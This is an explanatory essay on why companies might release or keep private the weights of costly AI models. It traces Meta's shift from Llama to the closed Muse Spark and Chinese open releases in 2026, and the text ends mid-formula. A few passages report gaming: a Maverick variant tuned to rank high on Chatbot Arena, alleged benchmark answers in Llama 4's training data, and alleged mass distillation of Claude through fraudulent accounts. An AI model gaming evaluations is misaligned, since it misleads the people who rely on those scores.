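# Would any company give away an AGI that cost billions to build? The business case for and against

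## The argument for giving a model away, up to April 2024

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. A developer finds those numbers by training the model, which means running it on huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by training it further. Some developers keep the weights private, and customers use these closed models through an app or an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. In August 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that it planned to open the weights of a model. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026)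 explained that people could download, inspect and modify the model without going through Meta's own products or API.

Companies often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* reported that the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source, said in July 2023 that Meta's Llama 2 model did not qualify because Meta restricts how people may use it. More than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*.

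A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for inference, or running the finished model, every time someone uses it. Both costs have been large and rising. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, said in mid-2024 that training a model cost about $100 million, according to Entrepreneur. The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away* cites his estimate from around that time that training and deploying a model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion in the coming years.

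Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known business case for publishing the weights of an AGI that would cost billions of dollars to build. In January 2024 he announced that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly" (VentureBeat, *Meta is all in on open source AGI, says Zuckerberg*). Over the next three months he explained why he thought this would pay.

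### Commoditizing a complement

The usual explanation of why a profit-seeking company gives software away comes from the programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002). It starts from complements, products that people tend to buy together, such as cars and gasoline. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises, so cheaper flights to Miami fill hotel rooms there. A company therefore wants the complements of its own product to be as cheap as possible. The lowest price a market can sustain is the commodity price, which results when many suppliers offer goods that buyers cannot tell apart. Spolsky advises companies to "commoditize" their complements in this way and make their profit on their own product.

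His main example is Microsoft, which supplied IBM with an operating system for the personal computer but took care not to make the license exclusive. Compaq and hundreds of other manufacturers could then copy IBM's machine and license the same system from Microsoft. Competition drove the price of PCs down, people bought more of them, and each one needed an operating system. Microsoft made a fortune from MS-DOS, while the hardware makers were left with thin margins.

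Microsoft made another company's product cheap, but the essay's open-source cases are closer to AI because the company gives away software it paid for. IBM spent millions on open-source business software. Spolsky's explanation is that IBM was becoming a consulting firm, and clients who spent less on software had more to spend on consultants. He also argues that Netscape gave away its web browser to sell the server software that browsers connect to. Netscape is poor evidence that the strategy works, as Spolsky half admits, because he may have read the strategy into events afterwards. The server business did poorly, Netscape's new owner dropped it, and he suspects that the management had no such plan and simply went along with its programmers.

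*Laws of Tech*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, generalizes the idea to any product built in layers. Each company tries to control one layer and to create enough competition in the others to keep prices there low. The owner of even a valuable layer may earn more by making it free. Gwern adds that a company can often do this with "small strategic investments", but a $10 billion model is not a small investment. He also gives an example of how the incentive can expire. In 2000 Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, let other firms build on its rules under an open license, partly to sell more copies of its own rulebook. In late 2022, when the game was far more popular, it tried to replace the license, but backed down when other publishers revolted. Similarly, a company that releases an AI model's weights cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded,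 but it can keep the next version private.

### Two tests

The gains and losses can be written down using six quantities, all in dollars. This is only a way to organize the argument and is not presented as a model that anyone has published or estimated.

- K is the training cost.
- U is the model's value in the company's own products.
- S is what the company saves because outsiders improve the model or find cheaper ways to run it.
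- B is the gain from weaker rivals and from not depending on them.
- H is the harm when rivals use the weights to compete with the company's other products.
- R is the profit it could make by keeping the model closed and selling access.

A company that builds the model and gives it away ends up with U + S + B − H − K. If it had built nothing, it would have zero. So building a model to give away pays if

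U + S + B − H > K.

This is the building test. A company that builds the same model and sells access ends up with U + R − K. Subtracting one result from the other gives the release test, under which giving the model away beats selling it if

S + B − H > R.

K and U drop out of the release test because the company has already spent the training money and can use the model in its own products whether or not it releases the weights. A training cost of $10 billion is thus a reason to hesitate before training, but not a direct reason to keep the weights afterwards. It matters indirectly because few rivals can match a very expensive model, and that scarcity raises both what customers will pay for access (R) and what competitors gain from a free copy (H).

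Invented figures show how two companies can own the same model and rightly do opposite things with it.

| Billions of dollars (invented) | Advertising company | Company that sells its model |
|---|---|---|
| K, training cost | 10 | 10 |
| U, value in own products | 9 | 1 |
| S, savings from outsiders | 3 | 1 |
| B, weaker rivals, independence | 2 | 1 |
| H, harm from rivals' use | 1 | 1 |
| R, profit from selling access | 2 | 15 |
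| Building test | 13 > 10, passes | 2 < 10, fails |
| Release test | 4 > 2, passes | 1 < 15, fails |

The advertising company would earn $3 billion by giving the model away and $1 billion by selling access. The other company would lose $8 billion by giving the model away and earn $6 billion by selling access. Nearly all of the difference comes from U and R, which reflect where each company makes its money.

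Meta's accounts show that it belongs firmly in the left-hand column. Its apps took in $133.0 billion in 2023, of which $131.9 billion came from advertising, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). Zuckerberg told analysts in April 2023, "We're not selling a cloud computing service", according to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). He said Meta therefore did better if the whole industry standardized on its tools and improved them, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon faced different incentives.

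Andrew Ng's letter *What If Large Language Models Become a Commodity?* (2024) reaches the same view from outside Meta. Ng, who teaches and invests in AI, thought that Google and Microsoft would gain more from a dominant closed model tied to their cloud services, but would do fine without one because they could host whichever models became popular. He worried about startups, which, unlike the giants, might not survive spending billions on a model that became a commodity.

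Meta also had ways to keep H small. Matt Rickard's *Why Did Meta Open-Source Llama 2?* (2023) points to two clauses in the license. One barred people from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve other large language models. The other required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta could refuse. Those terms kept the free offer from the few firms large enough to threaten Meta. In Rickard's reading, the model still weakened Google and OpenAI by giving their customers a free alternative.

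On the February 2024 call, Zuckerberg told investors how Meta benefits from releasing its models openly. He said that outside developers make the software safer and cheaper to run, and that if it becomes an industry standard, Meta can more easily build other people's innovations into its products. He added that researchers like to work on open systems, which helps with hiring. Hiring fits none of the six terms well, because it mostly makes the next model better or cheaper. His case assumed that turning a model into a product still takes a lot of work and that other open models would be available whatever Meta did. Both assumptions imply that H is small.

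### The $10 billion model

In April 2024 Meta released the first two of its Llama 3 models and was still training the largest. In the interview *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg whether he would open source a $10 billion model if it were totally safe and had passed its evaluations.

"As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg answered.

Patel asked again whether Meta would release a model that had cost $10 billion in research and development. Zuckerberg said that Meta would have to evaluate the question over time. Earlier in the conversation he had refused to commit to releasing everything Meta made, and had said that it would hold a model back if some change in its abilities made release irresponsible. He had also complained that many investors saw openness as a temporary stage before a company turns proprietary. Meta's decision two years later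 to keep its best model closed suggests that those investors were less mistaken than he thought, but his answer in 2024 was already conditional on Meta's own interest.

#### The Open Compute precedent

He told Patel that Meta does not publish Instagram's code but does publish low-level infrastructure, and that the biggest case was the Open Compute Project, through which it gave away the designs of its servers, network switches and data centers. The industry standardized on these designs, suppliers built for them in volume, prices fell, and Meta saved billions of dollars.

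The company's own announcements support the size of the savings, but they don't show that the release caused all of them. Facebook (2011), as the company was then called, said at the launch that its first data center on the new designs had cost 24% less to build out than its existing ones and used 38% less energy for the same work. It made these gains before it shared the designs with outsiders. Facebook's *Open Compute Project Summit* (2015) later put the savings at nearly $2 billion over three years, "thanks to OCP and related efficiency work". That total combines the savings from designing better hardware with the gains from publishing it, and the figures don't show how much came from each.

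The investment was also much smaller. Facebook and its partners had put tens of millions of dollars into the designs, and a $10 billion model would cost more than a hundred times as much. Facebook gave up no sales either, because it did not sell servers. Some of the savings came from larger production runs, which lower the price of each unit. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, so releasing a model has to save money in other ways, through better software for running it or chips that manufacturers tune to it because so many customers use it.

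#### What a 10% saving is worth

Zuckerberg said Meta would spend tens of billions of dollars, or a hundred billion or more, on AI over time. If outsiders worked out how to run the models 10% more efficiently, Meta would save billions or tens of billions, which he said was "probably worth a lot by itself".

A 10% saving on $100 billion is $10 billion, exactly the price of the model in Patel's question. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta planned capital expenditures (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers) of $30 billion to $37 billion for 2024, up from $28.1 billion in 2023. At that pace, $100 billion is about three years of spending. Zuckerberg gave the 10% as an illustration and offered no measurement to support it. The argument is sensitive to this figure, since a 1% saving would be $1 billion, a tenth of the model's price.

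It also depends on which spending the percentage saving applies to. Zuckerberg told Patel that much of Meta's stock of AI chips trained the systems that choose posts and videos for its feeds, and a more efficient way to run Llama would not necessarily make those systems cheaper. If half of the $100 billion went to running language models, a 10% saving would be worth $5 billion, and outsiders would have to find a 20% saving to match the cost of the model.

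S should include only savings that the release itself causes. Suppose inference becomes 10% cheaper, but Meta's engineers would have found six of those ten percentage points anyway, or outsiders would have found them while working on another company's open model. The release is then responsible for four points, or $4 billion on the full $100 billion. Zuckerberg's remark that other competitive models would be around, so that Meta was not giving away "some kind of crazy advantage", implies that rivals gain little from Llama, but also that some of the outside improvements would have reached Meta without it.

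However, the saving did not have to cover the whole $10 billion, because Meta wanted the model for its own products. Zuckerberg had come to believe that even customer-service bots and assistants for Instagram creators needed general reasoning, and that Meta's products would look lame if someone else solved reasoning first. If that use alone justified the training cost, a saving of 1% could justify the release, provided that Meta lost less than $1 billion in sales and in harm from rivals. The saving should therefore be compared with the profit Meta could have made by selling access, rather than with the price of the model.

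#### Apple and Google as gatekeepers

In his answer, Zuckerberg seemed to feel most strongly about control. Apple and Google run the operating systems on nearly all smartphones. He said that they take a share of what Meta earns there and that Apple had several times refused to let Meta launch a feature, which upset him more. He feared that a few companies with closed models would be able to control what everyone else could build with AI.

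A single decision by a gatekeeper could cost Meta as much in a year as Patel's hypothetical model. On Meta's February 2022 earnings call, its finance chief estimated the damage from Apple's changes to the iPhone's operating system, which limited the tracking of users for advertising, at "on the order of $10 billion" for that year (transcript published by the U.S. Department of Justice, 2023). Meta's revenue the year before had been nearly $118 billion.

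Most of this, though, is a reason to build a model rather than to publish one. Zuckerberg said it was worth it for Meta to build its own so that no other company could dictate to it, but a closed model in Meta's data centers gives the same protection. Release also gives an alternative to other developers who don't want to depend on OpenAI or Google, which keeps those companies from becoming gatekeepers for the industry and may pull developers toward Meta's tools. That benefit is real but more diffuse, and it is the only part of B that counts in the release test.

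#### A share of the cloud companies' revenue

Patel asked whether Meta expected to earn much by licensing its models to cloud companies. Zuckerberg said he did not know how significant the money would be, and that it was not the main thing Meta was doing. But he said the Llama license had a limit for the largest companies because Meta wanted a share if Microsoft or Amazon was going to resell the model. For Llama 2, Meta had deals with basically all the major clouds. So a company that publishes weights under such a license gives up the difference between what a closed model would earn and what the license brings in, rather than all of R.

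### When the model is the product

Zuckerberg acknowledged that his argument would fail if the model became "more of the product itself". Releasing it would then be "a trickier economic calculation", he said, because "you are commoditizing yourself". From what he could see, Meta was not in that position. Spolsky had mocked Sun Microsystems for this mistake. Sun made its money selling computers, yet it promoted the Java language, which lets the same program run on anyone's computer and so gives customers less reason to buy Sun's.

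AGI may well be such a case. Zuckerberg's argument that release does little harm relied on the work it takes to turn a model into a product. That work is design, programming and testing, and an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work can do it too. A rival that downloaded the weights would get the model and, in effect, the staff to build products around it, so H would grow. But Meta would keep its more than three billion daily users, their data and their habit of going where their friends are. An AGI could produce a copy of Instagram, but the copy would start with no users. An advertising business on that scale therefore has defenses that a software company lacks.

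The larger change is in R. The savings that outsiders can bring Meta have a ceiling, because nobody can save a company more than it spends. Even a 30% cut on $100 billion of spending saves only $30 billion. The profit from selling access to a system that does most office work has no such ceiling, as long as few others have such a system. AGI would easily pass the building test because it would be enormously valuable to use, and for much the same reason it would probably fail the release test. Competition could change that result. If several companies had equally good AGIs, the price of access would fall toward the cost of running them, R would shrink, and a company whose other business benefited from the model could again afford to publish the weights.

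Zuckerberg didn't expect this to be settled on a single day. He told Patel that AGI was not one thing and that abilities would arrive one after another. If so, a model could turn from infrastructure into product over several releases, and Meta would have to decide each time whether to give away the weights.

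## Costs rise and Meta stops releasing its best model, 2024 to April 2026

When Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, Gwern answered the objection that it makes no business sense to give away a model that cost $10 million to train, and soon perhaps $1 billion. He argued that the right amount to spend on commoditizing a complement depends on the profits the company is protecting, so it could be thousands of dollars or billions. He compared the spending to an insurance premium, and thought that Meta, then worth about $1.23 trillion, could reasonably spend at least a few billion on protection against the next platform that might displace it.

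At that valuation, a $10 billion model is worth its cost if releasing it lowers the chance of losing the whole company by about 0.8 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but the company has to pay for each new generation of models. Five $10 billion models would have to lower the risk by about 4 points in total.

Gwern didn't expect Meta to build the best model. A company with this motive wants the cheapest model that is good enough to stop its rivals from charging much for theirs. But training takes so long that Meta had to aim at the models its rivals would have next, so a good enough model cost more as other companies spent more.

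He also said Meta would lose interest if the threat went away. If GPT-5 turned out barely better than GPT-4 and language models became a permanent commodity, he expected Meta to release Llama 4 at full strength, since it had already bought the chips, but to put much less effort into Llama 5. Instead, AI kept improving, Meta's spending multiplied, and Meta stopped releasing its best model anyway. The insurance argument explains why a company would pay for a model, but it is less helpful in explaining what the company would do once the model became valuable enough to keep.

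Ben Thompson had a different reason for thinking that openness suited Meta. In *Meta and Open*, published in his business newsletter Stratechery in April 2024, he argued that Meta sells advertising around whatever people post, so it gains when anyone can make content cheaply. Much of the pictures and video made with AI would end up on Instagram and Facebook, whoever owned the tools. Meta therefore needed many models to be available, but it didn't need to have the best one. Thompson wrote that Meta would achieve its aims as long as no closed model won. In April 2026 he was still advising the company to open its models.

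His example of an expensive giveaway was Android, the phone operating system that Google lets manufacturers use for free. Google had put about $40 billion into it. Google also paid Apple around $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, which include about 30% of the world's smartphones. Thompson thought those payments would almost certainly be much higher without Android. So an advertising company can rationally give away something that costs far more than $10 billion if doing so keeps other companies from controlling its access to users.

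### Zuckerberg's defense in April 2025

Zuckerberg was still defending openness a year later, after Meta had released the first Llama 4 models. In April 2025 Patel asked him, in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, whether the Llama license was too demanding. DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, was publishing its models under the MIT license, which permits almost any use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised an open model and mocked Meta's rule for companies with more than 700 million users.

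Zuckerberg defended the rule much as he had in 2024, saying it was meant to make the big cloud companies negotiate before reselling Llama. He added that Meta was spending "many billions of dollars training these models". He said he would reconsider if the license drove people to other open models, but that the complaints so far had come from open-source purists, not companies.

Patel then asked whether Meta could stop building Llama and use other people's open models, now that there were several good ones. Zuckerberg said no, because Meta wanted models of particular sizes that would answer quickly enough for its voice products. He also doubted that the other open models would keep coming. He said some of their developers had preferred to keep their models closed until Llama appeared, and might be publishing only to compete with Meta. He cited Android as a warning, since it started out open,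 had no real open rival, and became increasingly closed.

Zuckerberg did not apply the lesson of Android to Meta, but Meta had the same incentive to stop giving its models away once doing so had served its purpose. His worry is also a reason to publish only if Meta's releases change what other companies do. If DeepSeek would publish its models regardless, Meta could benefit from cheap models without releasing its own.

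In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, conducted the same week, Zuckerberg told Thompson why Meta had never built a business selling access to its models. Meta had always earned more by using an extra GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs AI models, to improve its feeds and ads than it could by renting that computing power to outsiders. This opportunity cost made closed access look unprofitable for Meta even if customers wanted it. Meta was about to offer a paid Llama API at roughly its own cost, mainly to give developers one version they knew would work. Some of the companies hosting Llama 4 had introduced bugs, and many people's first impressions of the model came from those faulty versions.

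Thompson also asked whether companies that benefited from Llama should help pay for training it. Zuckerberg said Meta had talked to some of them, but without result. Companies he had expected to save money by adopting Llama had started training their own models. He was planning Meta's finances on the assumption that it would pay the full cost.

That failure weakens the two most encouraging precedents for giving away something expensive. Gwern had pointed to Linux, an open-source operating system that he thought would cost at least $10 billion to replace, but many companies share the cost of developing it. The other precedent is the Open Compute Project, where the rest of the industry adopted Meta's designs. In AI, the companies that might have shared the cost of Llama chose to compete with it.

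"The decision to open source is downstream from the decision to build it," Zuckerberg told Stratechery. Because Meta built its models for other purposes, releasing them added little cost, but Meta could also stop releasing them and still serve those purposes.

### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Llama 4 had already disappointed people by the time of these interviews. Meta had released two models, Scout and Maverick, and was still working on Behemoth, a much larger one with more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Patel pointed out that Maverick was 35th on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and that comparable closed models from OpenAI and Google seemed to beat it on major benchmarks. Zuckerberg answered that such rankings were easy to game. He said his team had fairly easily tuned a version of Maverick that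 could place near the top, but that the version Meta released did not have that tuning. *Life After Llama* recounts a more serious allegation from critics, that the training data for Llama 4 contained benchmark answers.

Meta then rebuilt its AI division. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. It also offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta delayed Behemoth by months. The New York Times reported that Wang and other executives had discussed abandoning it, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'*.

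The first public sign of a change in policy came on July 30, 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote in his letter *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a hint that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

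On Meta's earnings call the same day in July 2025, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked Zuckerberg whether his view of open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its infrastructure. Zuckerberg said that it had not particularly changed, because Meta had always released some models and kept others. But he added a commercial concern to the safety one. He said models were becoming so big that few outsiders could use them, and Meta would have to consider whether sharing one was useful or "primarily helping competitors".

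This argument is stronger than it may seem. Zuckerberg had told Patel that the most popular Llama 3 model was the one with 8 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the largest, so most outsiders evidently wanted a small model. He had also said that the whole value of a model like Behemoth lay in distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a bigger one. The smaller model could keep perhaps 90% or 95% of the bigger one's intelligence at a tenth of the size. But distilling a giant model requires running it, and other AI companies are the best equipped to do that. As models grow, fewer of the ordinary developers whose improvements would benefit Meta can use them, while its rivals still can. Meta then gains less from a release and is harmed more by it, so releasing Behemoth might not make sense even though releasing Llama 3 did.

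By October 2025, Zuckerberg had also moved away from the premise of Thompson's case. On Meta's earnings call that month, he said the company best at a given capability would get a large share of its value, and that matching what others could do would not be enough. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep its best model to itself. According to Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report, he had devoted a whole section of his opening remarks to Llama on the January call but mentioned the name only once on the October call.

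In December 2025, CNBC and Bloomberg reported that Meta's next model, known internally as Avocado, might be closed. Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) cited people familiar with the plans who said that Meta might sell access to the model. According to eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source*, a Meta spokesperson told CNBC that training was going according to plan and that there had been no meaningful change in timing.

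Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the rebuilt division, on April 8, 2026. It kept the weights private and said it hoped to open later versions. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark scored 42.8% on a difficult set of health questions in Meta's own tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came second with 40.1%. Muse Spark also led narrowly on a test of web research. Competitors might have wanted to copy Muse Spark, which was not true of Llama 4.

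### What the spending explains

Meta's planned capital expenditures roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2026. It planned to spend $30 billion to $37 billion in 2024, and in July 2025 it expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion that year. On its January 2026 earnings call, it forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, then raised the range in April to $125 billion to $145 billion. Gerut (2026) wrote in *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast* that investors had "flinched".

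Most of this money goes on data centers and chips that Meta will use for years, including for its feeds and ads, so none of these figures is the cost of training a model. The cost of a single model is much smaller and less certain. In mid-2024, Amodei put it at about $100 million and expected it to reach billions within a few years. Zuckerberg's "many billions" in April 2025 was a loose figure for a whole family of models. Even a $10 billion training run would equal only about 7% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026, at the midpoint of the April range.

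Higher spending should have strengthened one reason for openness. Zuckerberg had imagined in 2024 that outsiders' work could save Meta 10%, which would be worth $13.5 billion in a single year on a budget of $135 billion. But on its April 2026 earnings call, Meta attributed most of the latest increase in spending to the price of components, especially memory, and developers who improve a free model can do little about those prices.

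The spending did make investors impatient for a return. Meta's shares fell more than 6% in after-hours trading when it discussed its plans in October 2025, even though its sales had beaten expectations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s stock slides on AI bubble fears* (2025). In January 2026 Justin Post of Bank of America asked whether Meta could earn money beyond advertising, for example from subscriptions or from licensing its models through the cloud. In April Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what Zuckerberg was watching to make sure the investment would pay off. Zuckerberg said Meta usually builds a product, gets it to billions of people and then works out how to make money from it. He admitted he had no precise plan for how each product would grow. No analyst on the April call asked about open source.

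The Next Web (2026) suggested that a closed model offered Meta "economic relief" from its huge investment. Meta's statements only partly support this inference. Zuckerberg told analysts in October that people asked Meta almost every week to set up an API service or sell them computing capacity. He described this as an option if Meta built more data centers than it needed. But Meta was short of capacity, and in January its finance chief, Susan Li, expected the shortage to last through much of 2026. In April Zuckerberg said he was not against having an API, but that it was not the main focus.

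Advertising still brought in $55.0 billion of Meta's $56.3 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The new income that Li described on the April 2026 call would come from commissions, a premium version of Meta's consumer agent and services for businesses. Meta could have earned all of this with a model whose weights were public, but it would have faced more competition because anyone could have offered an assistant built on the same model. So the pressure for returns probably mattered more because it gave Meta more reason not to help rivals than because it led Meta to plan to sell access.

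### Rivals, weak results and safety

The evidence that Meta worried about helping rivals is fairly good, because Zuckerberg told investors so about eight months before Muse Spark came out. But the claim that DeepSeek changed Meta's mind depends mostly on anonymous sources. Fortune (2025) relayed a report by The Information that Meta had set up four "war rooms" in January 2025 to respond to DeepSeek, and that one of its infrastructure directors feared DeepSeek's latest model would outperform the next Llama. Digitimes, citing CNBC's sources, wrote that people at Meta were unhappy that DeepSeek had used Llama's architecture.

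DeepSeek did build some of its smaller models on Llama, as The Next Web notes, so a rival found Llama useful, but that doesn't show it needed Llama to catch up. When Patel brought up DeepSeek in April 2025, Zuckerberg praised its engineers for getting more out of the restricted chips they could buy in China. He also defended open models in that conversation, three months after the reported war rooms, so if DeepSeek persuaded him to change course, it didn't do so right away.

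Llama 4's poor reception only partly explains why Meta stopped releasing its best model. A weak model is hard to sell and does little to help rivals, so a company loses almost nothing by giving it away. The reception mattered more because it reduced what Meta gained from openness, since developers don't improve models they don't use, and because it prompted Meta to bring in new leaders. Engadget reported that Wang favored closed models, another claim that comes from press reports and not from Meta.

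Safety is the best-documented explanation, since Zuckerberg gave it in both the letter and the earnings call. But he tied it to "real superintelligence", and he described Muse Spark as an early step, with more advanced models already in training. If danger were the main reason for keeping weights private, Meta would probably release its early models and be more cautious with later, more capable ones. Instead, it kept the first Muse model closed and hoped to open later ones. It may have wanted time to develop safeguards, but this order makes more sense for a company that had just caught up with its competitors and did not want to share its model with them.

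## Chinese developers release near-frontier models, summer 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights. Three months earlier, Meta, which has far more money, had kept the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark, private. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked Kimi K3 third on its index of general ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's own announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), also placed the model behind those two.

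How far K3 trailed depended on the task. On a test of command-line work, K3 scored 88.3 and Sol 88.8. On a test that compares models' professional work head to head, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, K3 would win about 37% of those comparisons.

Moonshot published the weights on July 27. The license has a condition much like the one Meta put on Llama. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

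Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, followed with Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba offered the model through its API on August 2, and its Qwen team says it released the weights on August 12. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the model ranked fifth on the same index and second among open-weight models, after K3. The published version handles only text, while the paid one also accepts images and video. Companies that earn more than $50 million a year and sell access to the model, or to an assistant built on it, need a separate license.

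### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap by asking how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of the group's own estimates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) derives another from the length of the tasks models can complete. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

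| Source | What it measured | Published | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

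K3 came out after Epoch's May estimate and brought the two sides closer. The gap on Epoch's index had averaged eight points since January, and by September 1 Mozilla put it at five. The lag looks longer in hacking skills than in general ability. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so that gap had narrowed by the summer, but Epoch's October figure shows no sign of further narrowing.

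These lags run from one public release to another, and developers often have better models than the ones they sell. mtslive recounts in *Moonshot's Red Queen* that Anthropic finished the first stage of training its Mythos model in February 2026 but did not release Fable 5 until June. Open models are further behind than the table shows if the lag is counted from the end of training.

No developer seems to have published the weights of a model that led the field overall at the time. In AISI's tests the most capable models have always been closed, and the investor Tunguz (2026) wrote in July that open models had "never taken an open-water lead". DeepSeek came close in January 2025 with R1, which Taboga judges to have been roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning. Moonshot's K3 entered one ranking in first place, for building web pages. K3's release therefore shows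 what a company may do with the third-best model in the world, which is easier to give away than the best.

### Who pays, and why

Much of Moonshot's money comes from investors. Fortune (2026) reported that the company raised $2 billion in May 2026 from backers including Alibaba and Tencent, at a valuation of over $20 billion. The model Patel asked Zuckerberg about would cost five times that round, or $10 billion. Moonshot's revenue was running at about $300 million a year in June, according to Taboga.

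Moonshot's revenue comes from subscriptions and API access, which it can keep selling after it publishes the weights. Its main problem was a shortage of computing power. It stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it could not serve them, and US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that publishing the weights lets such a company "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. K3 can then reach customers Moonshot could not serve.

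In the release test, R was low because Moonshot could not have sold much more access anyway, and because the license lets it ask large hosts for a share. Seven companies were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Willison found that most charged exactly what Moonshot did, so the release did not immediately start a price war.

A chip shortage doesn't by itself make release profitable. Anthropic and OpenAI were also short of chips, and Ben Thompson argued that they responded by charging more. Moonshot was less able to raise prices while two better models were on sale.

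In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson argues that China is commoditizing its complements by releasing these models. The week K3 launched, President Xi Jinping called for open source in a speech and described AI as moving "from the digital world into the physical world". China dominates manufacturing and leads in areas such as robotics, so cheap AI everywhere would increase demand for what it makes. Thompson adds that China gains if free models weaken the American labs.

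This better explains why the Chinese government might approve than why Moonshot would pay, because a robot manufacturer that benefits from K3 doesn't send Moonshot any money. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who has visited the Chinese labs, writes that they published their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. He knew of no senior Chinese leader who had spoken publicly about open-source AI before that week, and by then Chinese companies had been publishing strong models for well over a year.

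Alibaba's case is less clear. It had sold its Max models only through its own services since the line began in January 2025, and its Qwen team described Qwen3.8 as the first open model of that class. Thompson wrote that Alibaba had stopped releasing its leading models earlier in 2026, and he suspected that Xi's speech had changed its mind. But Alibaba had at most paused the release of its other large models, so opening a Max-class model in August went beyond its earlier practice.

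Alibaba also had a commercial reason, because it sells cloud computing. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B* (2026), the company gives developers a small model with almost no conditions and expects the successful ones to switch to its paid API or negotiate a license. Fewer of them would owe the license fee than eWeek implies, since companies that use the large model only internally don't need to pay.

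### Learning from a closed leader

Distillation also works on a competitor's model. A developer sends it large numbers of questions through the API and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of doing this to its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. K3's best reported results later came in the same areas. According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train K3.

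People who accept that distillation happens still disagree about how much it saves. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Building these tasks is expensive, and Thompson argues that Chinese labs can skip much of that work by using American models as teachers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* similarly argues that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong model into a near-frontier one. Lambert thinks distillation contributed little to K3 and points to Moonshot's engineering, including design changes that the company says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into ability.

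Taboga gives a technical reason to expect limits. Suppose a model that imitates a teacher has a small chance ε of departing from the teacher's behavior at each step of a task. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

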